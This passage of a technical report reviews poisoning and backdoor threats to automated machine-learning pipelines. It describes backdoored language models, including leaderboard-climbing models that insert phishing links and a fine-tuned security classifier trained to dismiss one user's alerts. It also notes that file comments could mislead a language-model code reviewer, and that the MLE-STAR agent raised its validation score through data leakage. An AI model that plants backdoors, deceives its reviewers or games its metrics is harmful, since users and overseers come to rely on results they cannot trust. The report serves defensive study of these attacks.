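Later work confirms that architecture affects security, but mostly for evasion. Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, attacked five networks from two evolutionary search methods, DENSER and NSGA-Net. Attacks that took many small steps usually cut accuracy to or near zero, much as they do for hand-designed networks, though the DENSER network kept 18.10% accuracy under one of the two limits on how much an image could change. These attacks may have been too strong to reveal a gap between automatically designed and hand-designed networks, since the gap in Pang's tests also shrank as the permitted change grew.

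*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) evaluated every design in a search space and found that resistance to altered inputs depends heavily on the design. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024), which covers 6,466 designs, reports that their ranking can change after adversarial training. A search that tests networks without adversarial training may therefore choose the wrong one for a pipeline that adds it later.

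Some researchers have made robustness part of the search. In *Robust Neural Architecture Search*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) use a penalty to balance robustness against accuracy. They use noisy images during the search because these take less computation to make than adversarial ones. According to *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), a survey that includes this method, all the robust search methods it lists were evaluated only against attacks on finished models.

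*SoK* (2023) found that hand-designed networks differ greatly in how easily they can be backdoored through training data, so designing a network by hand does not guarantee safety. VGG was usually the easiest to attack and AlexNet the hardest, perhaps because larger networks can store more patterns from a few examples. *BackdoorBench* (2024) also found that the effect of architecture varies with the attack, but calls its observations preliminary. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of Pang's poisoning and backdoor comparisons.

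### Mithridates: scoring resistance as well as accuracy

*Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) tests resistance to backdoors during the search. It plants a harmless backdoor in the training data and favours settings under which the model fails to learn it. The method changes only the data and the score that the search uses, whereas many other defences require changes to the training program, which customers of a closed AutoML service often can't make.

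Its measure of security is the resistance point, roughly the smallest share of the training data that an attacker must compromise before the model learns a backdoor. To find it, an engineer trains models on data with more and more poison and records backdoor accuracy, the share of inputs with the trigger that receive the attacker's label. The resistance point is where this curve stops getting steeper. In practice, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the share $p^\circ$ at which backdoor accuracy $A_b$ is halfway between its values with no poison and with full poison:

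$$A_b(p^\circ) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A_b(0) + A_b(1)\big)$$

An attacker may have some success below this point, so it isn't a safe limit.

The engineer doesn't know which trigger an attacker will use, so the test uses a random pattern covering 5% of the input, which is unusually easy to learn. Realistic triggers are smaller or more complex and should need more poisoned data. Larger triggers would give an attacker little advantage, because a patch covering 2–10% of an image can already fool an unpoisoned model.

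The method has four stages. It searches for accurate settings, measures their resistance point, poisons the data at twice that level and searches again, and then measures the new resistance point. The second search has two goals, high accuracy on ordinary validation examples and low accuracy on the planted backdoor. A tool that handles several goals returns a set of compromises, and the engineer picks one. For a tool that accepts only one score, the engineer can combine them:

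$$\max_{c} \; w \, A_{\text{main}}(c) - (1-w) \, A_b(c)$$

An engineer who would give up 3 points of ordinary accuracy to remove 100 points of backdoor accuracy would set $w$ to 100/103, or about 0.97. If the tool accepts only one validation set, the engineer can add the pattern to the images in that set but keep their correct labels. A model then scores well only if it classifies accurately and ignores the pattern. The final training run uses the original data without the planted backdoor.

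### What the extra resistance costs

The next table shows the main results. The numbers of examples are calculated from the rounded percentages and the size of each training set.

| Dataset | Accuracy before and after | Resistance point before and after | Approximate number of examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 21 → 72 | 3.4× |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 50 → 197 | 3.9× |
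| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 3 → 16 | 5.3× |
| ImageNet | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 51 → 128 | 2.5× |
| RTE (pairs of texts) | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 10 → 39 | 3.9× |

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov summarise the gain as three- to fivefold, although it is smaller on ImageNet. They also tried four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10, including a single-pixel trigger and a clean-label attack. These required 2.7 to 3.7 times as much poison after the search, which lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 3.5 points.

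An attack can still be easy when it requires five times as many poisoned photos. The shop has as many training photos as CIFAR-10, and if its classifier behaved similarly, an attacker using the easy pattern would need about 16 photos instead of 3. One seller could upload that many in an afternoon. The measure is more useful with a quota, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest, because the shop could then estimate how many accounts an attacker would need.

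Much larger gains in resistance reduce accuracy far more. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 14.8 points when the resistance point rose about ninefold, and by 42.4 points when it rose about a hundredfold. The search also takes longer. The two searches trained 459 models in total, compared with 99 for the accuracy search alone.

Settings that stop a model from learning a few poisoned examples can also stop it from learning a few unusual but genuine ones, so accuracy may fall most on rare categories. When the researchers cut the number of cat pictures in CIFAR-10 to 500, the more resistant settings reduced accuracy on cats. In the shop, this could affect products with few photos.

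The AutoML extension is a demonstration on FashionMNIST, which the paper calls a toy example. The search could change the training settings and parts of a four-layer network, such as its convolution settings. The resistance point rose from 0.028% to 0.192%, a 6.9-fold gain, while accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.1%. Part of that gain comes from a lower starting point. The final resistance point was 1.6 times the 0.120% reached by tuning the training settings alone.

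Resistance to this kind of backdoor doesn't imply resistance to every attack in this report. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov exclude attacks on the training software and ready-trained models that already contain a backdoor. They also treat attacks on one chosen input separately, because a model may memorise such an input from a single poisoned example. MetaPoison's attack with altered dog photos targets one chosen input.

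### Later tests of tuning for security

The idea behind Mithridates has some later support from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a server. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, tuned only the honest devices' settings, such as learning rate and batch size. Against a strong attack called A3FL, this lowered backdoor accuracy by up to 20.9 percentage points. It also cut by up to 98.6% the time that the backdoor stayed more than 50% effective after the attacker left. Ordinary accuracy fell by 2.9 points. The benefit remained when the attacker adjusted its settings in response.

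Lachnit and Karame also found that earlier experiments could exaggerate an attack's strength. The original A3FL test sharply reduced the honest devices' learning rate just as the attack began. With a constant rate, the backdoor was much weaker and faded sooner, but ordinary accuracy fell by up to 9.7%.

Tuning a model to resist one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) studied evasion by transfer attacks, which the attacker prepares on a different model, and by query attacks, which rely on repeated queries to the target model. Momentum is the setting that carries part of each training step into the next. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increased one model's accuracy under transfer attacks from 0% to 4%, but reduced its accuracy under query attacks from 29% to 17% and on clean inputs from 95% to 84%.

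Neither study tests an AutoML search against poisoned training data. No published study appears to repeat the Mithridates AutoML example on a current tool, so the evidence for the 6.9-fold gain is limited to one small network and one dataset.

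## What changes when the pipeline finds its own datasets and models?

When a pipeline searches the web for its own models, code or data, anyone who can publish a page or upload a model can try to influence what it builds. In the online shop, a person chose the 200 configurations, and the photos came from the shop and its sellers. Newer pipelines give some of this work to agents, which are language models that plan and carry out tasks using tools such as a search engine. Researchers have shown how an attacker could exploit several of the public sources that agents may use, but no report of a real attack on an AutoML search has been found.

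### How MLE-STAR builds a model

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, describe an agent that writes complete machine-learning programs. The team, from Google Cloud and the South Korean university KAIST, defines the agent's task as finding the Python program with the highest validation score. The shop's search has the same form, but someone could read through its 200 options before the search began. Nobody can read through every possible program, so the agent's choices depend heavily on what it finds online. In the team's main experiments, it worked as follows:

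1. The user supplies a description of the task and the datasets.
2. A language model uses Google Search to find four recent, effective models and a short piece of example code for each. Outside material enters here, and the published prompt sets no conditions on who wrote it.
3. The agent writes a program around each model, runs it and records its score on validation data split off from the user's dataset. Code from a stranger's web page can now shape what runs on the user's computer.
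4. It takes the best program and adds the other models one at a time, averaging their predictions, until the score stops improving.
5. It switches off parts of the program to see which one matters most, then tries four ways of rewriting that part. It repeats this step four times.
6. It produces two programs in this way, tries several methods of combining them and keeps the combination with the best score.

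Pretrained weights are another likely route for a poisoning attack. For image classification, the agent mostly chose recent networks such as EfficientNet and ViT, which engineers often download already trained. If the example code downloads pretrained weights, running the program brings in a model that nobody at the user's organisation has examined.

Nam and colleagues added two automatic checks, neither designed to detect attacks. One makes sure the program uses all the data the user supplied, and the other checks for data leakage, which occurs when a program uses information it won't have in real use. In one competition without the leakage check, the agent built features from the answers it was supposed to predict. Validation accuracy rose from 81.88% to 86.77%, while accuracy on the test data fell from 80.33% to 73.43%. No attacker was involved, but the search still kept a damaging change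 because it raised the validation score. An attacker could publish example code with a similar flaw, and the leakage check might or might not catch it.

Users have a good reason to accept these risks. On 22 past contests from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, MLE-STAR reached medal level 43.9% of the time. With the same language model, AIDE, an agent that relies on the model's own knowledge, reached it 25.8% of the time. Part of the gain comes from MLE-STAR's method of refining programs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of web search. A user can also write a model description by hand, as the MLE-STAR team did for a network called RealMLP, so an organisation could choose some of the candidate models itself.

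### Agents that also fetch the data

MLE-STAR's instructions tell it to train only on the data the user provides. Trirat, Jeong and Hwang (2024), in *AutoML-Agent*, describe a system that covers the whole process from finding data to deploying the model. They presented it at the ICML conference in 2025. Several language-model agents divide the work:

| Stage | What the agents do | What can enter from outside |
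|---|---|---|
| Request | Check the user's instructions and convert them to a structured format | Nothing beyond the request |
| Planning | Consult external sources and write several plans | Text that influences the plans |
| Data | Find, prepare and analyse a dataset | A dataset |
| Models | Search for suitable models, tune their settings and rank them | Models and their descriptions |
| Execution | Write and debug the code for the best plan | Any data or models that the plan names |
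| Verification | Check the results against the user's requirements | Nothing new |

According to Trirat and colleagues, the data and model agents first use prompts to predict how each plan would turn out. A manager agent then picks the best plan, and another agent writes and runs the code. Because the main choice between plans comes before any training, the system is about eight times faster than SELA, a method that trains its candidates. But if the predictions draw on a publisher's claims about its own model, a false claim could lead the manager agent to pick a plan that uses a harmful model. This risk is an inference from the design. The verification stage might not remove it, because a model with a backdoor can meet all the user's stated requirements.

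Other agents also fetch data. *IMPROVE* (2025) describes Agent K, which collects data from a Kaggle address, trains a model and submits the results. The research agent in *MLR-Copilot* (2024) retrieves models and datasets in response to plain-language requests, and the paper cites Hugging Face's public collections as example sources. If the shop used an agent like these, an attacker could publish a set of product photos and wait for the agent to find it, without opening a seller's account.

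### Raising a harmful model's rank

Hugging Face held about 226,000 text-generation models in May 2025, too many for a pipeline to test them all, so it needs a shortcut, such as a leaderboard that ranks models by quality. If the pipeline always takes the top-ranked model, an attacker can get a harmful model selected just by raising its rank.

*Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 leaderboards for models that process or generate text, speech, images and video. Fifteen ranked models by their scores on a fixed test, and nine by users' votes. Eight of the test-based boards accepted outside submissions and, according to the paper, made their test data public. One board, MTEB, also let people submit scores they had calculated themselves.

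The team's method, TrojanClimb, starts with a good public model and trains it further to lower a combined loss:

$$L = c_1 L_{\text{poison}} + c_2 L_{\text{utility}} + c_3 L_{\text{rank}} + c_4 L_{\text{identify}}$$

The term $L_{\text{poison}}$ is low when the model shows the harmful behaviour, and $L_{\text{utility}}$ is low when it still does ordinary tasks well. $L_{\text{rank}}$ measures how far the model's test loss is from the loss needed for a chosen rank. An attacker may aim below first place because a suspiciously good result could prompt an inspection. $L_{\text{identify}}$ applies only to leaderboards that rank by votes, and is low when the attacker can recognise the model's answers. The constants weight the terms and can be zero.

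The next table shows the results for test-based boards. Attack success is the share of relevant test cases in which the model showed the harmful behaviour.

| Type of model | Harmful behaviour | Attack success before and after | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | Prefers negative documents about a chosen brand | 18.2% → 97.7% | 57 → 26 |
| Document search | Prefers documents with a chosen web link | 18.5% → 93.5% | 57 → 34 |
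| Text generation | Adds a phishing link to summaries of product reviews | 0% → 89.9% | 59 → 27 |
| Text generation | Gives children's poems a US theme | 0% → 83.0% | 59 → 39 |
| Speech | Reads text about a chosen brand in a slow, sleepy voice | 16.9% → 98.7% | 15 → 20 |
| Images | Adds a Nike logo when the request includes "boy" | 0.9% → 96.9% | 6 → 4 |

The starting figure for speech is about what chance would produce. The team counted a success when the clip naming the chosen brand was longer than the clips for four other brands, which would happen a fifth of the time if the name had no effect on clip length.

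Suri and colleagues calculated these models' scores on their own computers and worked out where each model would have ranked, without submitting any of them. They also built the image leaderboard themselves because no public test-based one existed.

Training on the test data probably explains much of the rise for document search and text generation. The text model was trained on all 198 questions of the test that determined its rank, along with 100 poisoned examples. The team couldn't train the speech model on its test's reference recordings, which were secret, and that model fell five places. The image model, which wasn't trained on test data, rose two places in a ranking of how well pictures matched their descriptions but dropped slightly in a separate ranking of image quality.

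None of the attack models ranked near the top of real leaderboards. A pipeline that chose only from the top four would not have selected any of them. Suri and colleagues argue that an attacker can aim for any rank, including first, but their experiments don't show this.

An attacker faces another obstacle if the pipeline tests its downloads on its own data. Memorised answers to a public test don't help a model classify the shop's photos, so a model that reached the shortlist by cheating could still lose the final comparison. To get through both stages, the attacker needs a model that is good at the shop's task, which is easier to make from a strong public model. The attack is auto-poisoning if the search would otherwise have picked a harmless model.

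The harmful behaviour survived the training that raised the models' ranks, with success rates of 83% or more. The experiments tested the models as an attacker would publish them, but a pipeline would often train a downloaded model further on its own data. The reported success rates don't show how much of the behaviour would remain after that.

### Votes and download counts

On vote-based leaderboards, users compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. An attacker who wants to vote for a particular model has to recognise its answers. In simulated contests, Suri and colleagues trained their models to produce recognisable answers, for instance by opening every review summary with the same harmless phrase. They never mistook another model for their own, and they missed their own in at most 0.2% of cases. They measured only recognition, not how many votes a model would have needed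 to move up the leaderboard.

Download counts are another sign of reputation, and users often download modified copies of well-known models. In May 2025, modified versions accounted for about 38% of text-generation downloads on Hugging Face. One person's compressed copy of Microsoft's Phi 3.5-mini had 304,000 downloads that month, almost as many as the original's 316,000. An attacker could present a harmful copy as an ordinary compressed or improved version and benefit from the original's reputation.

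Suri and colleagues propose several defences for leaderboards:

- Keep most of the test data secret, and use a separate hidden portion to detect models that trained on the public part.
- Verify voters' accounts, limit how fast they can vote and watch for unusual voting patterns.
- Replace the test prompts frequently, so that an attacker can't prepare for them.
- Scan submitted models and display security reports prominently, since a model's owner can currently close a report and make it hard to find.

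Some leaderboards already use versions of these measures, but the team did not test how well they would stop its attack. Secret test data would remove the advantage of memorising answers. It would be less effective against a model that performs well but contains a backdoor, because ordinary tests tend to miss backdoors.

### A security classifier that ignores one user

An organisation might also choose a model because it beats the one it already uses. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical team that protects critical infrastructure and uses a language model to sort security alerts. The team finds a fine-tuned version of its model (one trained further for a particular task) that scores better on a benchmark. It switches to this version without knowing that the publisher trained it to dismiss every alert about a user called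 Alice.

To test the idea, the researchers made up 1,000 simple alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious. They also wrote 200 malicious alerts about Alice and labelled them all benign. Half of these went into the poisoned dataset, and the other half were used for testing. They compared two language models before training, after training on clean data and after training on poisoned data.

| Model | Training | Accuracy on the validation set | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
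|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Clean | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that a poisoned model can look like a large improvement while hiding a complete blind spot for one user. However, the poisoned models may have labelled every alert benign. About 85% of the ordinary alerts were benign, so a model that did this would score about 85% on them.

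The untrained Qwen model's 17.3% and the poisoned models' 82.7% add up to 100%, which also suggests that the untrained model called every alert malicious and the poisoned ones called every alert benign. If so, the poisoned models would have dismissed everyone's malicious alerts, not just Alice's. The paper doesn't report how many of the other users' malicious alerts the poisoned models caught, which would settle the question.

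The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a selective backdoor. The tests by Tajalli and colleagues on Vertex AI are stronger evidence, because their poisoned models stayed accurate on datasets where a model that always gave the same answer would have scored much lower. Karlsen and Eilertsen's figures still show, like the streaming tests, that selecting models by plain accuracy can favor a useless one. A search that compared only the original Llama model with the poisoned one would have picked the poisoned one, which had an accuracy of 82.7% against 18.0% for the original. If the search had averaged the accuracy on benign alerts with the accuracy on malicious alerts, a model that always gave the same answer would have scored only 50%.

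### A trusted name with a different model behind it

A pipeline can load a harmful model even if somebody checked the original. Programs usually request a Hugging Face model by its author and name, for example "PhotoLab/product-sorter". In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that anyone could register the author name of a deleted account. The new owner could then upload a different model under the same author and model name.

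Users may notice if the author deletes the account, because requests for the model fail until someone registers the name. They have less warning if the author first transfers the model to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so programs continue to work. If the author then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model takes precedence over the redirect.

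Unit 42 demonstrated the problem on two commercial services. Google's Vertex AI let customers deploy selected Hugging Face models, and its list of verified models included several whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model with hidden code that connected back to their server. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the environment running it and, from there, limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

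They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names. Kaggle's catalogue included several vulnerable models too, so a user could be exposed without visiting Hugging Face.

Hidden code of this kind could be especially dangerous in an AutoML search because it can run as soon as the pipeline loads a model to test it. A model with a backdoor can do harm in service only if the search selects it, but hidden code could compromise the system even if its model ranks last. Unit 42 did not test this scenario, and its Vertex AI demonstration used the service's model catalogue, not its AutoML search.

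After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began daily scans for models whose authors had disappeared, and Vertex AI now blocks their deployment. Unit 42 advises developers to request an exact version of a model, keep a checked copy in their own storage, and search their code for names that someone else could register. Searching the code is harder with agents because they write new code for each task, so the pipeline would have to check it just before running it. Requesting an exact version also doesn't help if the agent's first choice is already an attacker's model.

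### Have attackers used any of this?

Researchers reused the names on Vertex AI and Azure to demonstrate the technique, and removed the hidden code afterwards. The trade publication SecurityWeek also describes these as demonstrations. Unit 42 didn't identify any criminal use of the technique in its account, and no documented case has been found of an attacker's replacement model reaching an automated service this way.

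The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and called attacks on agents' supply chains "severely under-studied". Chu found no defence in those papers against supply-chain attacks that put harmful content in a model's weights or training data. The survey's search also left out most company security notices and talks at hacker conferences, where a real incident might first be reported. Victims may also fail to notice a well-made backdoor.

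## What can human verification catch?

Human verification is most useful against tampering that looks wrong, such as a picture of a kettle labelled as a shoe or a list of search options with 300 duplicates. In experiments, reviewers found most mislabelled images but missed most subtly altered ones and usually missed backdoors in a network's code.

### Where a reviewer can step in

A person can check the shop's weekly rebuild at three points.

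| Check | What the reviewer looks at | What the reviewer might notice | What would probably look normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, before the search | New training photos, the 1,000 validation photos, their labels and who uploaded them | Wrong labels, or hundreds of photos from one new account | Clean-label poisons |
| Search space and code | Changes to the 200 configurations, the scoring rule and the software packages | Repeated options, or an unexplained change to the scoring rule | A few extra lines that detect a trigger, or an EVAS design made of standard parts |
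| Winning model, before deployment | Its structure and its scores on trusted photos | A fall in accuracy, or a component that nobody approved | A targeted error or a backdoor that leaves the scores unchanged |

A team that checks only the winning model relies on the least informative of these. Langford and colleagues built 12 types of architectural backdoor and trained each network alongside a copy without the backdoor, using the same random seed. The two networks in each pair ended up with exactly the same weights, so a reviewer who looked only at the weights and the accuracy would have missed the backdoor. The networks with backdoors ran more slowly, typically by about 5%, but candidates in a search often differ in speed by more than that.

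The model an AutoML tool selects can also be hard to understand. Some tools combine models into an ensemble, and in several cases Saad and colleagues could not work out which models an ensemble contained.

### Why nobody can review every candidate

The shop's search produces 200 trained candidates a week, or 10,400 a year. An architecture search such as DARTS chooses from about $10^{18}$ designs, and a person looking at one per second would need more than 30 billion years to see them all. But they all use the same eight operations, so a reviewer can approve the operations once instead of every combination. This check would keep out a harmful block but not an EVAS design.

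*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes an industrial system in which people make few of the decisions. The system improves recommendations in a gaming app run by the Chinese company NetEase. Language-model agents propose changes, write the code, train the models and test them on stored data. The team counted 1,586 completed evaluations in several months of logs. People make decisions at only two points: engineers choose which candidates to try on a limited share of users, and a launch review determines whether a candidate goes to everyone. The team reports nine launch reviews with positive results, or about one for every 176 evaluations.

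Ordinary software with fixed rules controls the steps in between. For example, it rejects a candidate that worsens a protected measure, no matter how well the candidate scores on the main measure. Zhang and colleagues designed these rules to prevent mistakes and did not test them against an attacker.

They also found a weakness that matters for any late approval step. Each change the system accepts becomes the starting point for later experiments. If a candidate wins by luck, the error stays in the baseline, and the record looks like steady progress. A harmful change could survive the same way. By the time a person compares the newest candidate with the previous one, both might contain it. The shop could reduce this risk by also comparing each winner with an older model that someone has checked thoroughly.

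### Checking a sample of 500 photos

Suppose an attacker has slipped 250 poisoned photos into the shop's 50,000 training photos, the same share as in MetaPoison's test on Google Cloud AutoML. An employee checks a random sample of 500. Each poisoned photo has a 1% chance of landing in the sample, so the employee will see 2.5 of them on average. Let $N$ be the number of photos, $n$ the sample size, $m$ the number of poisons and $r$ the chance that the employee recognises a poison on seeing it. The chance of noticing at least one is then approximately

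$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\,r\right)^m$$

If the employee recognises every poison, $r$ is 1 and the result is 92%, which is also the chance that the sample contains at least one poison. If the employee recognises only one poison in twenty, the result falls to 12%. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller attacks. Its last column uses a recognition rate of 92%, close to the rate at which professional labellers recognised wrong labels in the study described below.

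| Poisoned photos among 50,000 | Chance that the sample contains any | Chance of noticing any at 1 in 20 | Chance of noticing any at 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 92% | 12% | 90% |
| 50 | 40% | 2.5% | 37% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.25% | 4.5% |

The calculation assumes that the sample is random, that every poison is equally hard to recognise, and that whether the employee recognises one poison is independent of whether they recognise the others. The last assumption may be too optimistic. If one employee in twenty knows what this kind of poison looks like and the others never recognise it, the chance of noticing the 250 poisons is only about 5%, because it depends on who does the check.

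An employee who recognises one in twenty poisoned photos would have to check about 12,000 photos to have a 95% chance of noticing the attack. At five seconds each, that would take almost 17 hours every week. Checking all 50,000 photos would almost certainly reveal the attack, but the employee would find only about 12 or 13 poisoned photos and leave more than 235 in place. Noticing the attack is therefore useful mainly if the shop then stops the rebuild and traces where the photos came from.

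### How well people recognise poisoned images

The best evidence on recognition rates comes from Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of the images in each set, using a different attack for each. They then recruited 48 professionals from three data-labelling companies and gave each person one set to inspect, so that three people inspected each set. The inspectors saw each image with its label and judged whether the image was clean and matched the label.

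| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Poisoned images that the labellers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 1 | 8.3% |
| The image and the label | 10 | 10.8% |
| Only the image | 5 | More than 86% |

The labellers also flagged 9.13% of the clean images as poisoned, so they flagged the altered images with correct labels only slightly more often than clean ones. If the false alarm rate was similar in every set, the difference is at most about five percentage points, which makes one in twenty a reasonable assumption for the sampling example.

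False alarms would make it hard to recognise a poisoned photo that was correctly flagged. At the same false-alarm rate, the employee who checks 500 photos would flag about 45 clean ones. Someone would have to investigate all of them to find any poison, and the employee recognises only one poisoned sample in eight.

Zeng and colleagues studied a related task, choosing a small set of clean images that other defences can rely on. Human selection would help little with this task when the attack changes only the images and not their labels. Starting from 1,000 images with 100 poisons, the labellers would pass roughly 818 clean images and at least 86 poisoned ones, so the poisoned share would fall only from 10% to about 9.5%. If the poisoned images had wrong labels, the share would fall to about 1%, but even that can be too much. One detector found 99.95% of poisoned images when it had 100 clean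 images for comparison, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned.

This is another reason for the shop to photograph its own validation products.

The study used CIFAR-10 pictures, which are tiny and blurry. This may explain some of the false alarms, and a small change might be easier to see in a large product photo. But one image in ten was poisoned, and the labellers knew they were looking for bad data. An employee who expects to find nothing may pay less attention. The low miss rate for wrong labels comes from a single set of images.

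### The validation set deserves the first look

The employee can check 1,000 validation photos in less than an hour and a half, at five seconds each, and doing so can stop the relabelling attack described earlier. The attacker changed six labels so that candidate B would beat candidate A by 906 to 904. Correcting one of those labels produces a tie, and correcting two makes A win again. If the employee recognized wrong labels at the rate Zeng's team measured, they would almost certainly find at least two.

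An attacker can make wrong labels harder for a reviewer to catch by choosing ambiguous photos. A picture of a combined phone stand and charger could belong in either of two categories, so a reviewer might accept the attacker's label. Zeng and colleagues did not test labels chosen to be plausible.

False alarms matter here too. If the employee flagged 9% of the clean validation photos and changed their labels, the about 90 new errors could affect the ranking much more than the attacker's six. A second person should therefore confirm each correction.

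### How well people find backdoors in code

Langford and colleagues tested 11 people from a university computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates. In the first part, the participants looked at pairs of network designs for a minute each and chose the one they preferred. Nobody had told them that some contained backdoors. In six of the pairs, one design had a backdoor, and the participants preferred it in 12 of 36 choices. They chose mainly by simplicity, coding style and familiarity.

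In the second part, the researchers explained what an architectural backdoor does and gave participants two minutes to look for suspicious code in each design. Participants found the backdoor 37% of the time, according to the widely quoted result. That matches the individual results, which add up to 11 discoveries in 30 attempts, but the text of the 2024 preprint reports 10 discoveries in 55 cases. The 55 cases appear to include 25 reviews of clean designs.

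How often participants found the backdoor varied greatly between designs. They found the one in EfficientNetV2 in four of five attempts, but the one in GoogLeNet in only one of eight. Another design hid its backdoor behind letters from other alphabets that look like an ordinary "x". The code editor displayed a warning about these characters, but only one of six participants identified the backdoor. Participants also suspected harmless code in 10 of the 25 reviews of code without a backdoor.

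The 37% comes from a study that Langford and colleagues published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. Its participants came from a university department, so Childress and colleagues are wrong to attribute the figure to "professional reviewers". The sample is also too small to estimate how professionals would do.

A newer study, *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026), found even lower detection rates for backdoors in models that process both pictures and text. The participants were 14 practitioners, 11 of them students and three working in industry. Each received a clean file and a backdoored one for each of two models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP.

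| | Langford and colleagues | Briglia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 | 14 |
| Time before the warning | One minute per design | 15 minutes for four files |
| Choices in favour of the version with a backdoor | 12 of 36 | 18 of 28 |
| Time after the warning | Two minutes per design | Five minutes for four files |
| Backdoors found after the warning | 11 of 30 | 1 of 28 |

Before the warning, none of Briglia's participants raised a security concern. After it, one person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL and nobody found the one in BLIP. The two studies used different models and backdoors, so the lower rate doesn't show that reviewers have become worse. Both research teams say their samples are too small for general statistical conclusions.

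The test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the participants already had the right files and didn't have to find them among many others. But they had little time, and a careful reviewer with a full day might do better.

The participants also had a clean version of each file. A program that compares two files line by line would have shown the changed code, which made up only 1–1.5% of the original file. When a shop updates a library that supplies its search options, the employee can use the same method, reviewing only the changes and asking why each one is there. This doesn't help with a design that is new to the shop, because there is no trusted earlier version.

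For new designs, Langford and colleagues suggest that reviewers read only certain parts. A trigger detector needs data whose meaning the attacker can predict, such as the original photo or the network's final output. A reviewer can therefore follow the photo to the first trainable layer and check that nothing alters or copies it on the way, then do the same near the output. Searching for known malicious code is less promising because a list of forbidden patterns would never be complete. With four basic operations, the researchers found 1,067 exact ways to build just one of the logic gates that make up their detectors.

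Diagrams of the network can help, but some leave out the relevant parts. Torchviz, a common tool, displays only parts with trainable weights, and most architectural backdoors have none. Harmless networks can also look suspicious. In a diagram, part of YOLOv5, a popular program for finding objects in pictures, looks much like a backdoor.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read far more code than a person, but there is little evidence on how well they find architectural backdoors. In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave the six backdoored designs from their study to two free chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. GPT-3.5 found none of the backdoors. Bard found many and generally did better than the human participants, but it often flagged harmless code and sometimes refused to answer.

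The paper's summary that language models outperform people therefore rests on one chatbot and six files. Both chatbots are long out of date, and current models are much better at programming, so the result probably underestimates what current models could do. Nobody appears to have published the same test on them.

In AutoLR, language-model agents already criticise one another's proposals before the system uses computing time on them. They look for unsupported assumptions, changes that can't work and risks to important measures, but not specifically for sabotage. Even if they approve a proposal, it changes nothing permanent until ordinary software has verified the result. The shop could similarly use a language model to point an employee to suspicious lines, without letting it approve them. However, the model would be reading text the attacker wrote, and the attacker could use comments in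 a file to mislead it into judging the code safe.

Briglia and colleagues instead built a detector that monitors the model while it runs. It learns how the model's internal values normally change from layer to layer and flags inputs that produce an unusual pattern. When the trigger was present, it flagged 92.4% of inputs for BLIP and all 500 for Qwen3-VL. Its false alarm rates were 9.93% for BLIP and 2.6% for Qwen3-VL. It also identified the trigger word in 499 of the 500 Qwen3-VL cases. But the detector can reveal the backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, so it would not help an employee who has to approve the model beforehand.

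### Deference to automation

An approval step achieves little if the reviewer approves whatever the search recommends. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output automation bias. The shop's employee might see a new winner every Monday with slightly better accuracy than the last. After a year without problems, the employee could start clicking "approve" out of habit.

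Studies of AutoML have focused more on what makes people trust its results than on whether people notice bad ones. In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) defined trust as willingness to deploy a model produced by an automated tool. They began by asking four graduate students to try commercial tools from Google, Microsoft, IBM and H2O for 30 minutes each. All four said they didn't understand some of what the tools were doing, and one said this would stop them from using a tool.

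The researchers then compared a basic AutoML interface with one that also displayed the distribution of the input data and explained how the tool created new features. The additional information raised people's ratings of trust and understanding. In a separate task, data scientists ranked types of information by their importance for trust, placing performance measures and visualisations highest.

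This preference is a problem when someone has poisoned the data, because a model with a backdoor can have performance measures as good as a clean model's. Drozdal and colleagues did not include a poisoned model in their study, which measured how much people trusted the tool, not whether that trust was justified.

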